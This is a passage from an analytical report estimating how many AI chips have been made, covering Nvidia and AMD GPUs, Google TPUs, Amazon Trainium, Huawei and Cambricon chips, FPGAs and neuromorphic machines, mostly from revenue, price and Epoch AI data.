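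The product mix is a weak point in the estimate. The 2024 figure includes about 110,000 units of the MI300A, a cheaper model aimed at scientific computing. The supercomputer El Capitan took 44,500 of these, mostly in the second and third quarters, but Epoch AI's table shows sales peaking in the fourth. If AMD did not sell the other 65,000 and the revenue came from MI300Xs instead, it would have sold about 30,000 fewer GPUs in total. The 2025 revenue is also in doubt, because AMD gave no figure like the $5 billion. Epoch AI's range for the second quarter runs from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

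### Nvidia's sales since October 2025

In *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, Duprey (2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate of 2,957,362 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. This is an amount of compute, although Duprey calls it a unit volume. Epoch AI counts each Blackwell package as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Nvidia sold roughly 1.2 million packages that quarter and 4.5 million in all of 2025.

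The formula can also give rough counts for 2026. The table below assumes that hardware is 97 per cent of compute revenue, as before, and prices every GPU as a B300, at $38,000 to $49,000. This simplification is tolerable because the B300 already accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* also forecasts that Blackwell, led by the B300, will make up over 70 per cent of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026.

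| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue | GPU packages implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | about $62 billion | about $51 billion | 1.0 to 1.3 million |
| 26 April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 million |
| 26 July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $71 billion (assumed) | 1.4 to 1.8 million |
| 25 October 2026 | $107.6 billion | about $86 billion (assumed) | 1.3 to 1.7 million, plus Rubin |

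The January revenues are calculated from the growth rates NVIDIA reported for the April quarter. If Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are too high, as the comparison with Huang's figure suggests, the true counts are in the upper part of each range.

The table includes assumed figures because Nvidia changed its reporting. In spring 2026 it began to divide data-centre revenue by type of customer, and its July results release no longer separates compute from networking. S&P Global (2026) gives the new split for that quarter as $48.7 billion from hyperscale customers, mainly the big cloud and internet companies, and $40.3 billion from everyone else. This split helps estimate who bought the GPUs, but not how many were sold. The table therefore keeps compute at 80 per cent of the total, its share in April. Networking had been growing faster than compute, so 80 per cent may be too high. At 75 per cent,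 the July range would fall to between 1.3 and 1.7 million.

Blackwell's successor, Rubin, also arrived in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Rubin earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. The table's count of older GPUs excludes this revenue. At an assumed $60,000 per package, it would represent about 330,000 Rubin packages, or fewer if it includes networking. With Rubin included, Nvidia has sold about 15 or 16 million packages since early 2022. Each Rubin package also holds two GPU dies, so any Rubin count Nvidia announces may need to be halved.

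The same report gives $106 billion for a segment called Compute & Networking, which is easy to mistake for compute revenue. Using that figure would inflate the October count by almost a quarter. Nvidia also now sells its Vera CPUs separately and makes an inference accelerator called the Groq 3 LPX, neither of which is a GPU. If Nvidia books both under compute, assigning 97 per cent of compute revenue to GPUs, as before, will overcount them.

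## Estimating how many custom ASICs have been made

Forecasters can't count most custom ASICs by dividing revenue by price, as they do for GPUs. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and rent out computing time on them, so the chips have no sales price.

A forecaster can't simply use some other revenue figure, as Amazon's case shows. In April, Amazon (2026) put the revenue of its chips business at more than $20 billion a year, and said it would be about $50 billion if the business sold the chips it produced this year to Amazon's cloud division and to outsiders. The lower figure includes rent on chips installed in earlier years, and the higher one depends on prices Amazon has not published. Both also include Graviton, an ordinary server CPU.

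SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2, the AI chip Amazon installed in 2024 and 2025, costs the company about $4,000. At that price, $50 billion a year would buy 12.5 million chips. But *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is only 2.3 million a year, presumably including Nvidia's GPUs.

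According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips made for Google from the revenue of Google's supplier, the number for Amazon from a single disclosure, and the numbers for the Chinese makers from an annual report and analysts' estimates. The table gives the results in packages.

| Chip | 2024 | 2025 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | 2.19 million | 2.35 million, to 2 November | chips supplied by Broadcom |
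| Amazon Trainium2 | about 300,000 | about 1.1 million | chips delivered |
| Amazon Trainium1 and Inferentia | 200,000 to 1 million | no estimate | chips made or deployed |
| Huawei Ascend | about 450,000 | about 800,000 | chips made or shipped |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 25,000 | about 110,000 | chips sold |

### Broadcom's revenue and the price of a TPU

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so the number of TPUs can be estimated from Broadcom's side of the deal:

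TPUs = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share ÷ price per TPU

Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in its fiscal year 2024. Some of this came from networking chips, but Broadcom's executives have said that custom AI chips account for 65 to 70 per cent, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for these chips were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

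Less data is available for 2025. Custom chips made up about 65 per cent of Broadcom's $20 billion in AI revenue, or $13 billion, and analysts put Google's share of that at around 90 per cent, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI also scaled up Google's 2024 spending on custom chips by 75 per cent, the rise in Google's total capital expenditure. This gives $12 billion to $13 billion, but $13 billion would mean that Google was Broadcom's only custom-chip customer.

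The price has to be estimated from the bill of materials. Epoch AI starts with the logic die, dividing the price of a wafer by the number of good dies it yields. It then adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), TSMC's advanced packaging, and smaller items such as the circuit board, power delivery and testing. It leaves out networking because Broadcom books that revenue separately. The total is $4,600 to $5,500 for a TPU v7, Google's newest model in 2025, and $1,600 to $1,900 for the smaller v6e. Memory accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that HBM costs roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At $15, the 192 gigabytes on a v7 cost about $2,900, compared with $480 for the 32 gigabytes on a v6e.

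Broadcom's gross margin turns this cost into the price that Google pays:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Tan said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, which was then about 75 per cent. In 2025 the company said they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55 per cent. Tan later rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI settled on a range of 50 to 65 per cent. With the middle of both ranges, a v7 costs Google:

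$5,050 ÷ (1 − 0.575) = $11,900

Epoch AI's own median is $12,000. The margin matters because the price is the production cost divided by one minus the margin. A v7 would cost $10,100 at a 50 per cent margin and $14,400 at 65 per cent, so $12 billion would buy either 1.19 million chips or 830,000.

Outside estimates support most of these prices. One semiconductor research firm came close to Epoch AI's medians for three earlier models, but it put the v7 at only $8,000. The news site The Information reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. Rising memory prices could soon make all of these figures too low. If HBM prices rose by half and Broadcom kept its margin, a v7 would cost about $3,400 more, and $12 billion would buy only about 780,000 of them.

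### What $12 billion buys

A forecaster with the right prices still needs to know which TPUs Google bought. For $12 billion, Google could buy 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100 each or 1 million v7s at $12,000 each. The unit count varies almost threefold with the product mix, which neither Google nor Broadcom publishes.

The amount of compute varies far less. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a v6e 1,836 trillion, and a v7 about 4,600 trillion according to Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*. One v6e is therefore worth 0.93 H100e and one v7 about 2.33:

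2.93 million v6e × 0.93 = 2.7 million H100e

1.00 million v7 × 2.33 = 2.3 million H100e

Switching the whole budget from v6e to v7 cuts the number of chips by 66 per cent but the compute by only 14 per cent, because the two models cost Google a similar amount per unit of compute (about $4,400 and $5,100 per H100e, respectively). The table shows that older models do not fit this pattern. Its H100e values come from the database Epoch AI published in January 2026.

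| TPU model | Median price | Chips for $12 billion | H100e per chip | Compute for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.20 | 0.9 million H100e |
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million H100e |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million H100e |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million H100e |

The v6e costs about 50 per cent more than the v5e and is almost five times as fast, so confusing the two distorts the compute total much more than the unit count. In January 2026, after comments from experts, Epoch AI revised its TPU model to assume that Google had moved to new chips faster, especially to the v6e, and that Broadcom's margins were slightly lower. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimate of TPU compute rose by 36 per cent, while the estimated number of units rose by only 5 per cent.

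Such mistakes are easy to make because Google does not phase in a new TPU over several quarters, as Nvidia does with its GPUs. Epoch AI believes that production switches almost directly from one model to the next within each of two lines, one for cheaper inference chips and one for larger training chips. The v7 follows the v5p in the training line, so it can overlap with the v6e, which is in the inference line. Epoch AI estimates that the v7 accounted for a sixth of Google's TPU spending in the third quarter of 2025 but only 7 per cent of the units. If it had accounted for half of the spending, the quarter's total would be 24 per cent lower in units and 4 per cent lower in compute.

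The annual totals also show that TPU counts alone are a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom supplied 2.19 million TPUs in 2024 and 2.35 million in the first ten months of 2025, an increase of 8 per cent. Their combined compute tripled, from 0.73 million to 2.17 million H100e, because the v6e replaced the v5e.

### TPUs in 2026

Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue is becoming harder to estimate as Broadcom takes on more customers. HSBC expected the share to fall to 78 per cent in 2026. Google has also added the chip designer MediaTek as a second partner, according to Third Bridge, a firm that interviews industry experts. Any TPUs that MediaTek supplies won't appear in Broadcom's accounts.

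IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google now also sells complete TPU systems for use in customers' own data centres, with Anthropic among the buyers. These sales give TPUs a sales price, but it covers much more than the chip. Morgan Stanley's forecast for the sales implies about $26 billion per gigawatt. Peddie puts the million TPUs that Anthropic has committed to at just over a gigawatt, which makes the price at least $26,000 per TPU, more than twice what Google pays Broadcom for a v7. Dividing Google's sales by the $12,000 chip price would therefore overstate the number of TPUs sold by more than a factor of two. Adding the result to a count based on Broadcom's revenue would also count the same chips twice.

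Estimates for all of 2026 still differ widely. An expert interviewed by Third Bridge expected Google to deploy 2 million to 3 million TPUs, while Peddie reports that production forecasts had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. Deployment trails production, so both could be right. But 4 million v7s at $12,000 each would cost $48 billion, four times what Google spent on TPUs in 2025. If the 4 million forecast is right, Broadcom's accounts should show a similar jump.

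### Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s

Amazon designs Trainium through its own subsidiary and pays its outside design partners far less than Google pays Broadcom, so supplier revenue is of little help in estimating how many Trainium chips have been made. Epoch AI instead used satellite images and Amazon's statements to roughly estimate the number of chips in Project Rainier, a pair of data-centre campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi.

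You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimated that the Indiana campus would have 1 million Trainium2s by 9 January 2026 and that the one in Mississippi had another 300,000. They took this to be about half of all the Trainium2s that Amazon had deployed:

1.3 million ÷ 0.52 = 2.5 million

Epoch AI considered 2 million to 3 million Trainium2s plausible. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match on 23 March.

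Part of the error came from the chip count at the two campuses. You and colleagues had assumed that Amazon met its target of 1 million chips in Indiana by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later put the count at about 714,000 in Indiana and 320,000 in Mississippi, for a total of 1.03 million. This correction alone would have reduced the original estimate to about 2 million.

The rest of the error came from the assumed share of chips at the campuses. If Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2s, the campuses held 74 per cent of them, not 52 per cent. You and colleagues based the lower share mainly on Amazon's rental revenue from Trainium2, which grew by 150 per cent in the quarter after Project Rainier came online. They inferred that the campuses held over half of the rented chips, but three-quarters would have fitted that evidence just as well. They then allowed for chips that Anthropic had used before the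 campuses opened and for those that Amazon used itself, both of which raised the estimated total.

A better estimate was also available to You and colleagues. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2s would be made that year. The researchers thought this was too low because they believed Project Rainier alone already had 1.3 million. But adding the roughly 300,000 Trainium2s from 2024 to the bottom of the bank's range gives about 1.4 million, which is more than the 1.3 million they attributed to Project Rainier.

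Even with the corrected site counts, this kind of evidence leaves a wide range. Epoch AI's later model assumes that the campuses held 70 to 85 per cent of Anthropic's Trainium2s, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2s. Dividing the campus count by both shares gives a central estimate of 1.9 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval, and matches the model only if both shares are near the top of their ranges, such as 85 and 87 per cent. The campus count is useful as a minimum, but each uncertain share a forecaster divides by widens the range above it.

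Some of the site evidence still doesn't fit. Epoch AI estimates that the two campuses had 750,000 Trainium2s by mid-2025. That equals all the deliveries to Amazon in Epoch AI's revised timeline up to then, 300,000 in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, and would leave none for Amazon's own services or for Anthropic's earlier capacity. In late 2025, TrendForce reported that, according to Amazon, Project Rainier had nearly 500,000 Trainium2s online across several data centres. Epoch AI takes this figure to mean the Indiana campus alone. If it covered both campuses, the mid-2025 estimate was far too high.

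Amazon's own figure is also imprecise. The company said on its earnings call that it had "landed" "over 1.4 million" chips, which could mean delivered or in operation. The figure probably describes early February, five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests these doubts add perhaps 10 per cent uncertainty in either direction, which is small compared with the 1.1 million chips it had to remove. At 0.67 H100e per Trainium2, that correction removed about 740,000 H100e, or 4 per cent of the roughly 18 million in Epoch AI's January 2026 database.

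### Amazon's older and newer chips

Analysts disagree even more about the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, across all models. If 300,000 of these were Trainium2s, the other million were older chips. A SemiAnalysis chart shows only relative production, with the older chips made in 2024 equal to about 14 per cent of all Trainium2s made in 2024 and 2025. With 1.4 million Trainium2s over those two years, this gives only about 200,000 older chips, and about 500,000 Amazon chips in total for 2024.

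Omdia may have counted more Trainium2s than SemiAnalysis did, but that can explain only part of the gap. If all 1.3 million had been Trainium2s, Amazon would have added just 100,000 in 2025, when it was filling two huge campuses for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis's figure may also be too low. You et al. report that in summer 2024 Amazon was using 80,000 Trainium1s for a single product, its shopping chatbot Rufus. That would be 40 per cent of a year's output of older chips, although Amazon may have installed some of them before 2024.

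The disagreement has little effect on estimates of total compute. Epoch AI rates an older chip at about 0.19 H100e, so a million of them equal 190,000 H100e and 200,000 equal 38,000. The difference is about 1 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026.

Trainium3, the successor to Trainium2, is a bigger and growing gap in the estimates because Amazon hasn't said how many it has. Amazon said in April that it had begun shipping the chip at the start of 2026 and that customers had already reserved nearly all of the supply. In February, Epoch AI left Trainium3 out because the only evidence it found for the volume was a year-old Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 in 2025.

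Jassy's remark about one accelerator every 14 seconds sets an upper limit for Trainium3. At that rate, Amazon could be adding no more than about 570,000 of its own chips a quarter, even if it had stopped installing GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that 650,000 Trainium2s were delivered in the second half of 2025, or about one every 24 seconds. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a delivered chip may wait weeks for installation.

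Revenue gives only a rough sense of growth. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports that Amazon's chips business passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion in July, up from $20 billion in April. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the same October earnings call, says Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027. Forecasters may then have a sales price to use.

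### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon is unusual among the Chinese makers in publishing unit volumes. According to its annual report for 2025, it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436. These totals cover all its products, including small chips for edge devices such as cameras, so Epoch AI had to work out how many were Siyuan 590s, the company's main data-centre chip.

The report also gives growth rates, from which Epoch AI calculated the figures for 2024. Production had risen by 410 per cent and sales by 202 per cent, so Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Epoch AI assumed that the 25,000 were all Siyuan 590s and that the other 13,900 chips sold were edge chips. Cambricon's edge business earned 6.54 million yuan that year, or about 470 yuan per chip. In 2025 it earned 3.39 million yuan:

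3.39 million yuan ÷ 470 yuan = about 7,200 edge chips

117,436 − 7,200 = about 110,000 Siyuan 590s

The 2024 estimate is weak because it treats all the chips Cambricon made that year as data-centre chips. The production figure covers all products, so the estimate implies that every edge chip sold that year came from existing stock. However, independent estimates of Siyuan 590 shipments in 2024 are similar, at 25,000 to 26,000. For 2025, the assumptions about edge chips make little difference. If Cambricon sold no edge chips, the count would rise by only 7 per cent, to 117,436, and if edge chips sold for half the assumed price, it would fall to about 103,000.

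Separating the two products matters more for the growth rate. Cambricon's total unit sales tripled in 2025, but its sales of data-centre chips more than quadrupled. Its reported target for 2026 is 500,000 units, of which at most 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Cambricon still supplies very little compute. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100e, though its true speed is uncertain. At that rating, the 110,000 sold in 2025 were equivalent to about 29,000 H100e, or about 160 of Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell racks.

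### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei publishes no comparable figures for its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI compares and combines analysts' estimates. For 2024 most of them agree on 400,000 to 450,000 of the older 910B, though the Financial Times reported only 200,000. SemiAnalysis adds about 50,000 of the newer 910C. The estimates for 2025 are much further apart:

| Source of the estimate | 910B | 910C | Total |
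|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Such a count would exclude chips that Huawei built with processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad, which it had obtained before the United States tightened its export controls. If so, 200,000 and 800,000 could both be correct, because they count different sets of chips. The lower figure would be the better guide to how many chips Huawei can make once its imported parts run out.

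Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is far more detailed than the others, which are known mainly from press reports. This is reasonable, but it makes the Huawei total depend heavily on one firm's projection. Epoch AI describes its uncertainty ranges for Ascend units as "relatively unprincipled".

Here the product mix has the opposite effect to the choice between v6e and v7 TPUs. A 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e and a 910B about 0.34, so although Bernstein's total is only 13 per cent below SemiAnalysis's in units, it is 30 per cent lower in H100e (about 390,000 against 550,000). Getting the mix right therefore matters more for Huawei than getting the total number of chips right.

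### The makers left out

Epoch AI does not count AI chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and several smaller firms. It thinks these chips together make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on industry estimates, supply-chain data and what it calls limited and shallow research into individual companies. It also judges that any of these firms would have attracted more attention if it were as large a maker of AI chips as AMD.

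Component supply limits how many chips could be missing from Epoch AI's database. Epoch's *Methodology* for component supply describes how it estimates the world's quarterly output of logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM, then works out how much of each went into the chips in the database. Only what remains could have gone into chips from other makers. This is a weak check on Groq and Cerebras, which designed their chips to hold a model's weights in memory on the processor itself, without HBM, so a shortage of spare HBM doesn't limit how many they could have made.

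A rough sum from public figures also supports the 10 per cent limit. Epoch AI estimates that the makers it covers total about 20 million H100e, so the others would need more than 2.2 million to exceed the limit. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, most of them probably older models much slower than an H100. Even 900,000 of them, at an assumed fifth of an H100 each, would add only 180,000 H100e. Intel's most ambitious target for its Gaudi chips in 2025, which it probably missed, would have added about 250,000 H100e. Groq expected revenue of $500 million that year, which would buy about 110,000 H100e even at the low price that Google pays for a v6e.

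These come to 540,000 H100e, a quarter of what it would take to break the limit. Microsoft, Cerebras and everyone else would have to supply another 1.7 million. Microsoft has published little about how many Maia chips it has installed, but Epoch AI believes both it and Meta make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips that are missing from the database. The limit therefore looks plausible for computing power at the start of 2026. It does not apply to unit counts, where several hundred thousand slow MTIA chips would make up a much larger share.

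The missing share may also be growing. HSBC's figures for Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue imply that other customers' share roughly doubles, from about 10 per cent in 2025 to 22 per cent in 2026. Meta has also launched a newer chip, the MTIA 300, so its future output may matter more than its older chips do.

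## Estimating FPGA and neuromorphic volumes for AI

Epoch AI's database leaves out FPGAs and neuromorphic chips, and the chips' makers seldom say how many they sell for AI. Forecasters can still bound the volumes. FPGA makers report revenue, which gives an upper bound on the number of FPGAs sold for AI. Most of the neuromorphic chips anyone has counted are in a few research machines, which give a lower bound on the neuromorphic total.

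### What $2.7 billion of FPGAs could be

TechInsights' *Narrative* valued the market for data-centre processors at $136.3 billion in 2024 and put FPGAs at less than 2 per cent of it:

$136.3 billion × 0.02 = $2.7 billion

This estimate covers every FPGA in a data centre, whatever its use. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Generative AI at the Core of a $372 Billion Data Center Processor* gives a total of $147 billion for the same year, which would raise the ceiling only to $2.9 billion. The two sources differ more in their breakdowns than in their totals. TechInsights' 15 per cent share for ASICs is about $20 billion, while the Edge AI and Vision Alliance figure for AI ASICs is $9 billion. An FPGA share could be off by as much, depending on what an analyst counts.

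To set an upper limit on the number of FPGAs sold, we need the lowest plausible price, and FPGA prices vary enormously. Cherney reports in *Altera renoue avec la croissance grâce à l'IA et à la robotique* that Altera's chief executive, Raghib Hussain, values the FPGAs in one robot at $100 to several hundred dollars. Deloitte put total FPGA sales in 2016 at about $4 billion, which implies an average price of $2,000 if makers sold 2 million chips and $400 if they sold 10 million. At the top end, AMD lists the Alveo V80, a data-centre card with one large FPGA, at about $9,500.

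| Price per FPGA | FPGAs for $2.7 billion |
|---|---|
| $100 | 27 million |
| $400 | 6.8 million |
| $2,000 | 1.4 million |
| $9,500 | 290,000 |

The strict ceiling of 27 million is too high to be useful, since it exceeds the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia has sold since early 2022. Chips as cheap as the ceiling assumes are too small to do much neural-network work. The last two rows are a better guide for FPGAs large enough for that work.

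### Altera's and AMD's accounts

Altera's revenue was $1.54 billion in 2024, according to Intel, which owned the company at the time. That includes sales to industrial, communications and military customers as well as data centres. Even if all of it had come from data centres, other makers would have had to supply $1.2 billion to reach the ceiling. If only a third had, which is an assumption, AMD and the smaller makers would have had to supply about $2.2 billion.

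AMD's accounts are easy to misread here. Its Embedded segment contains much of the former Xilinx business, and the totals in Peddie, in *AMD reports fourth-quarter revenue up 11% to $10.3 billion*, imply what the segment earned in 2025:

$34.6 billion − $16.6 billion (data centre) − $14.6 billion (client and gaming) = $3.4 billion

AMD (2026) books FPGAs for data centres in its data-centre segment, alongside server CPUs and Instinct GPUs. Its embedded revenue therefore comes mainly from the FPGAs that a forecaster of AI hardware wants to exclude, plus some ordinary processors, so growth in the embedded segment is weak evidence of AI demand. Constellation Research's *AMD's Q4 data center, PC revenue drives results* put that growth at 3 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, when revenue was $950 million. Growth reached 29 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $1.1 billion, but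 ABC Color's *AMD aumenta sus ingresos un 45 % en el tercer trimestre* (2026) attributes the rise to aerospace and defence, cars, communications and industry.

AMD's data-centre segment had revenue of about $12.6 billion in 2024, calculated from its 32 per cent growth in 2025. Instinct GPUs brought in more than $5 billion of that. If AMD had sold $2.2 billion of FPGAs to data centres, they would have made up well over a quarter of the remainder, which also includes AMD's entire server CPU business. That share seems too high, so the true total for data-centre FPGAs was probably some way below $2.7 billion.

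Altera's revenue is also evidence against a boom that the counts have missed. It fell from $2.9 billion in 2023 to $1.5 billion in 2024. Cherney attributes the fall partly to customers buying AI GPUs instead and partly to market share lost to AMD's Xilinx. Hussain said sales grew by more than 20 per cent in 2025 and he expected growth of about 20 per cent in 2026. Those rates would bring revenue to roughly $2.2 billion in 2026, still about a quarter below its 2023 level.

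Altera has not published exact figures since Intel stopped including it in its accounts. However, NDTV Profit's *Intel-Backed Altera Files Confidentially For US IPO Amid AI Boom* reports that the company filed draft papers for a stock-market listing in September 2026. A public prospectus would have to include revenue and might separate data-centre sales from the rest.

### How many of them run neural networks

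Most data-centre FPGAs probably support AI chips rather than replace them. Altera says they prepare data, handle networking and perform "AI inference orchestration", which means directing work to the processors that run the model. Many sit on network cards or in data processing units (DPUs), which take over networking and storage tasks from a server's CPU.

Neither Altera nor AMD gives the share that does the neural-network arithmetic itself, so any discount is a guess. Suppose it is between 10 and 30 per cent of the $2.7 billion:

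| Share of revenue from AI | Revenue | FPGAs at $9,500 | FPGAs at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $270 million | 29,000 | 136,000 |
| 30% | $820 million | 86,000 | 409,000 |

Jon Peddie Research forecasts an even smaller market, with shipments of FPGA AI chips passing $100 million by 2031. That implies less than $100 million today, and $100 million would buy only 11,000 to 50,000 chips at these prices. The firm may count only FPGAs sold specifically for AI. A range of 10,000 to 400,000 chips a year covers both approaches. This is too wide to be useful as a unit forecast, but it hardly affects a forecast of total spending, because even $820 million is less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's compute revenue in 2024.

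### Microsoft after 2018

Microsoft's FPGAs were Deloitte's main evidence for a large AI market. In May 2018 Microsoft opened Project Brainwave to outside customers, but only as a limited preview for accounts in one Azure region (Feldman, 2018, *Microsoft Launches FPGA-Powered Machine Learning for Azure Customers*).

The installed base was much larger than that service. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft previews FPGA-based machine learning service for Azure* reports that the FPGAs in Azure servers had a combined speed of more than an exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. Nvidia rated a single V100 GPU at 125 trillion low-precision operations a second, so 8,000 V100s would match an exaflop. The Summit supercomputer had more than three times as many. The comparison is rough because the article doesn't give a number format for the exaflop figure, but the hundreds of thousands of FPGAs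 clearly had less computing power than the same number of V100s.

Brainwave's advantage was its short response time. A GPU usually waits to collect several requests into a batch, so that each weight it fetches from memory serves all of them. An FPGA pipeline can start on each request as soon as it arrives, without batching. Microsoft's *Project Brainwave* reports that this improved both delay and throughput more than tenfold on one type of network used in Bing. Microsoft was still promoting the system at its 2019 developer conference, both for use in Azure and in a device for customers' own sites.

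Microsoft has since turned to a custom ASIC for large models. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft introduces AI accelerator for US Azure customers* describes the Maia 200 as an inference chip made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, with memory bandwidth of 7 terabytes a second. This fits the usual move from FPGAs to ASICs as a task grows. Microsoft may well have kept FPGAs for networking, but the size of that fleet is no longer very useful for estimating AI hardware.

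### FPGAs against current GPUs

The performance case for FPGAs has weakened since Deloitte's forecast. Deloitte cited an early-2017 paper in which FPGAs beat GPUs by 50 per cent on some neural-network tasks and by 440 per cent on others. On a third group they were only slightly faster but did 130 per cent more work per watt. The largest gains came from using very low-precision numbers. Nvidia has since added tensor cores to its GPUs that handle 8-bit and, later, 4-bit numbers, which removes much of that advantage.

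Positron, an American start-up that sells inference servers built from FPGAs, made a more recent comparison in 2025. It claimed that its server produced 280 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, while drawing 2,000 watts. For a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, it gave 180 tokens a second and 5,900 watts. By these figures, Positron's server produced about 4.6 times as many tokens a second per user for each watt.

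The comparison is biased toward the FPGAs. It comes from the seller, and the model fits on a single H200, so a buyer would hardly need eight. Speed per user is also a poor measure of a GPU server's total output, because the server handles many users in each batch. The H200 is now a generation behind. Still, the result suggests that FPGAs can compete where a customer wants quick answers from a small model. But Positron chose an ASIC for its next product, which is less encouraging for FPGA volumes.

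Memory is a harder limit for larger models. To produce one token for one user, a chip normally has to read every weight in the model. AMD's V80 card can read about 820 gigabytes a second. If a model has 8 billion weights of one byte each, the limits for a single user are:

V80: 820 GB per second ÷ 8 GB = about 100 tokens a second

Maia 200: 7,000 GB per second ÷ 8 GB = 875 tokens a second

These are upper limits. A server can raise the first one by splitting the model across several FPGAs, but the customer then needs eight or nine cards, at about $9,500 each, to match the memory speed of one Maia 200.

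### Counting neuromorphic chips machine by machine

Intel and Sandia Lab News (2024), published by the American laboratory that uses the machine, both give 1,152 as the number of Loihi 2 chips in Intel's Hala Point. ZDNET's *Intel's Hala Point, the world's largest neuromorphic computer, has 1.15 billion neurons* lists 768 Loihi 1 chips for the previous system, Pohoiki Springs. Zhejiang University in China has announced two large machines, and Leipzig University in Germany has bought one based on SpiNNaker2, a chip developed in Dresden and Manchester.

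| Machine | Announced | Chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohoiki Springs | 2020 | Loihi 1 | 768 |
| Darwin Mouse | 2020 | Darwin 2 | 792 |
| Hala Point | 2024 | Loihi 2 | 1,152 |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | Darwin 3 | 960 |
| Leipzig | 2025 | SpiNNaker2 | 4,320 |

The total is about 8,000 chips over six years, or roughly 1,300 a year. This is a lower bound because it excludes smaller systems and the Loihi chips that Intel has supplied to other research groups. The total also depends on what counts as neuromorphic. The SpiNNaker2 chips in the Leipzig machine contain ordinary processor cores that simulate neurons largely in software, and excluding that machine lowers the total to about 3,700.

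A bigger uncertainty is a SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden, designed for about 35,000 chips. Including all of them would raise the total more than fivefold, so a forecaster should count the chips installed rather than the number planned. Announcements also tend to give the number of cores instead of chips. Hala Point has 140,544 cores, or 122 per chip, and the Leipzig machine has 152 per chip, so counting cores as chips would inflate the total more than a hundredfold.

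None of this amounts to a commercial market. VentureBeat's *Intel unveils Hala Point, its second-generation neuromorphic computing system* notes that Hala Point is a research prototype that Intel does not plan to sell.

### Sensor chips and market forecasts

Companies that sell neuromorphic chips mostly offer small ones for sensors, such as a microphone that listens for one word, so these belong in a separate count from data-centre chips. Revenue gives a rough ceiling on unit sales for BrainChip, one of the few listed makers, which reported about $0.4 million in 2024. That would be 1,600 units at $249, the price of a small plug-in card with its Akida chip, or 40,000 at an assumed $10 for a bare chip.

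The real number was probably lower, since BrainChip also earns money from engineering work and from licensing its designs. Licensing could eventually make this method unreliable, because if another company builds the design into its own product and pays a few cents per copy, millions of chips could produce very little revenue for BrainChip. Other makers, such as SynSense and Innatera, are privately held, so their sales are harder to check.

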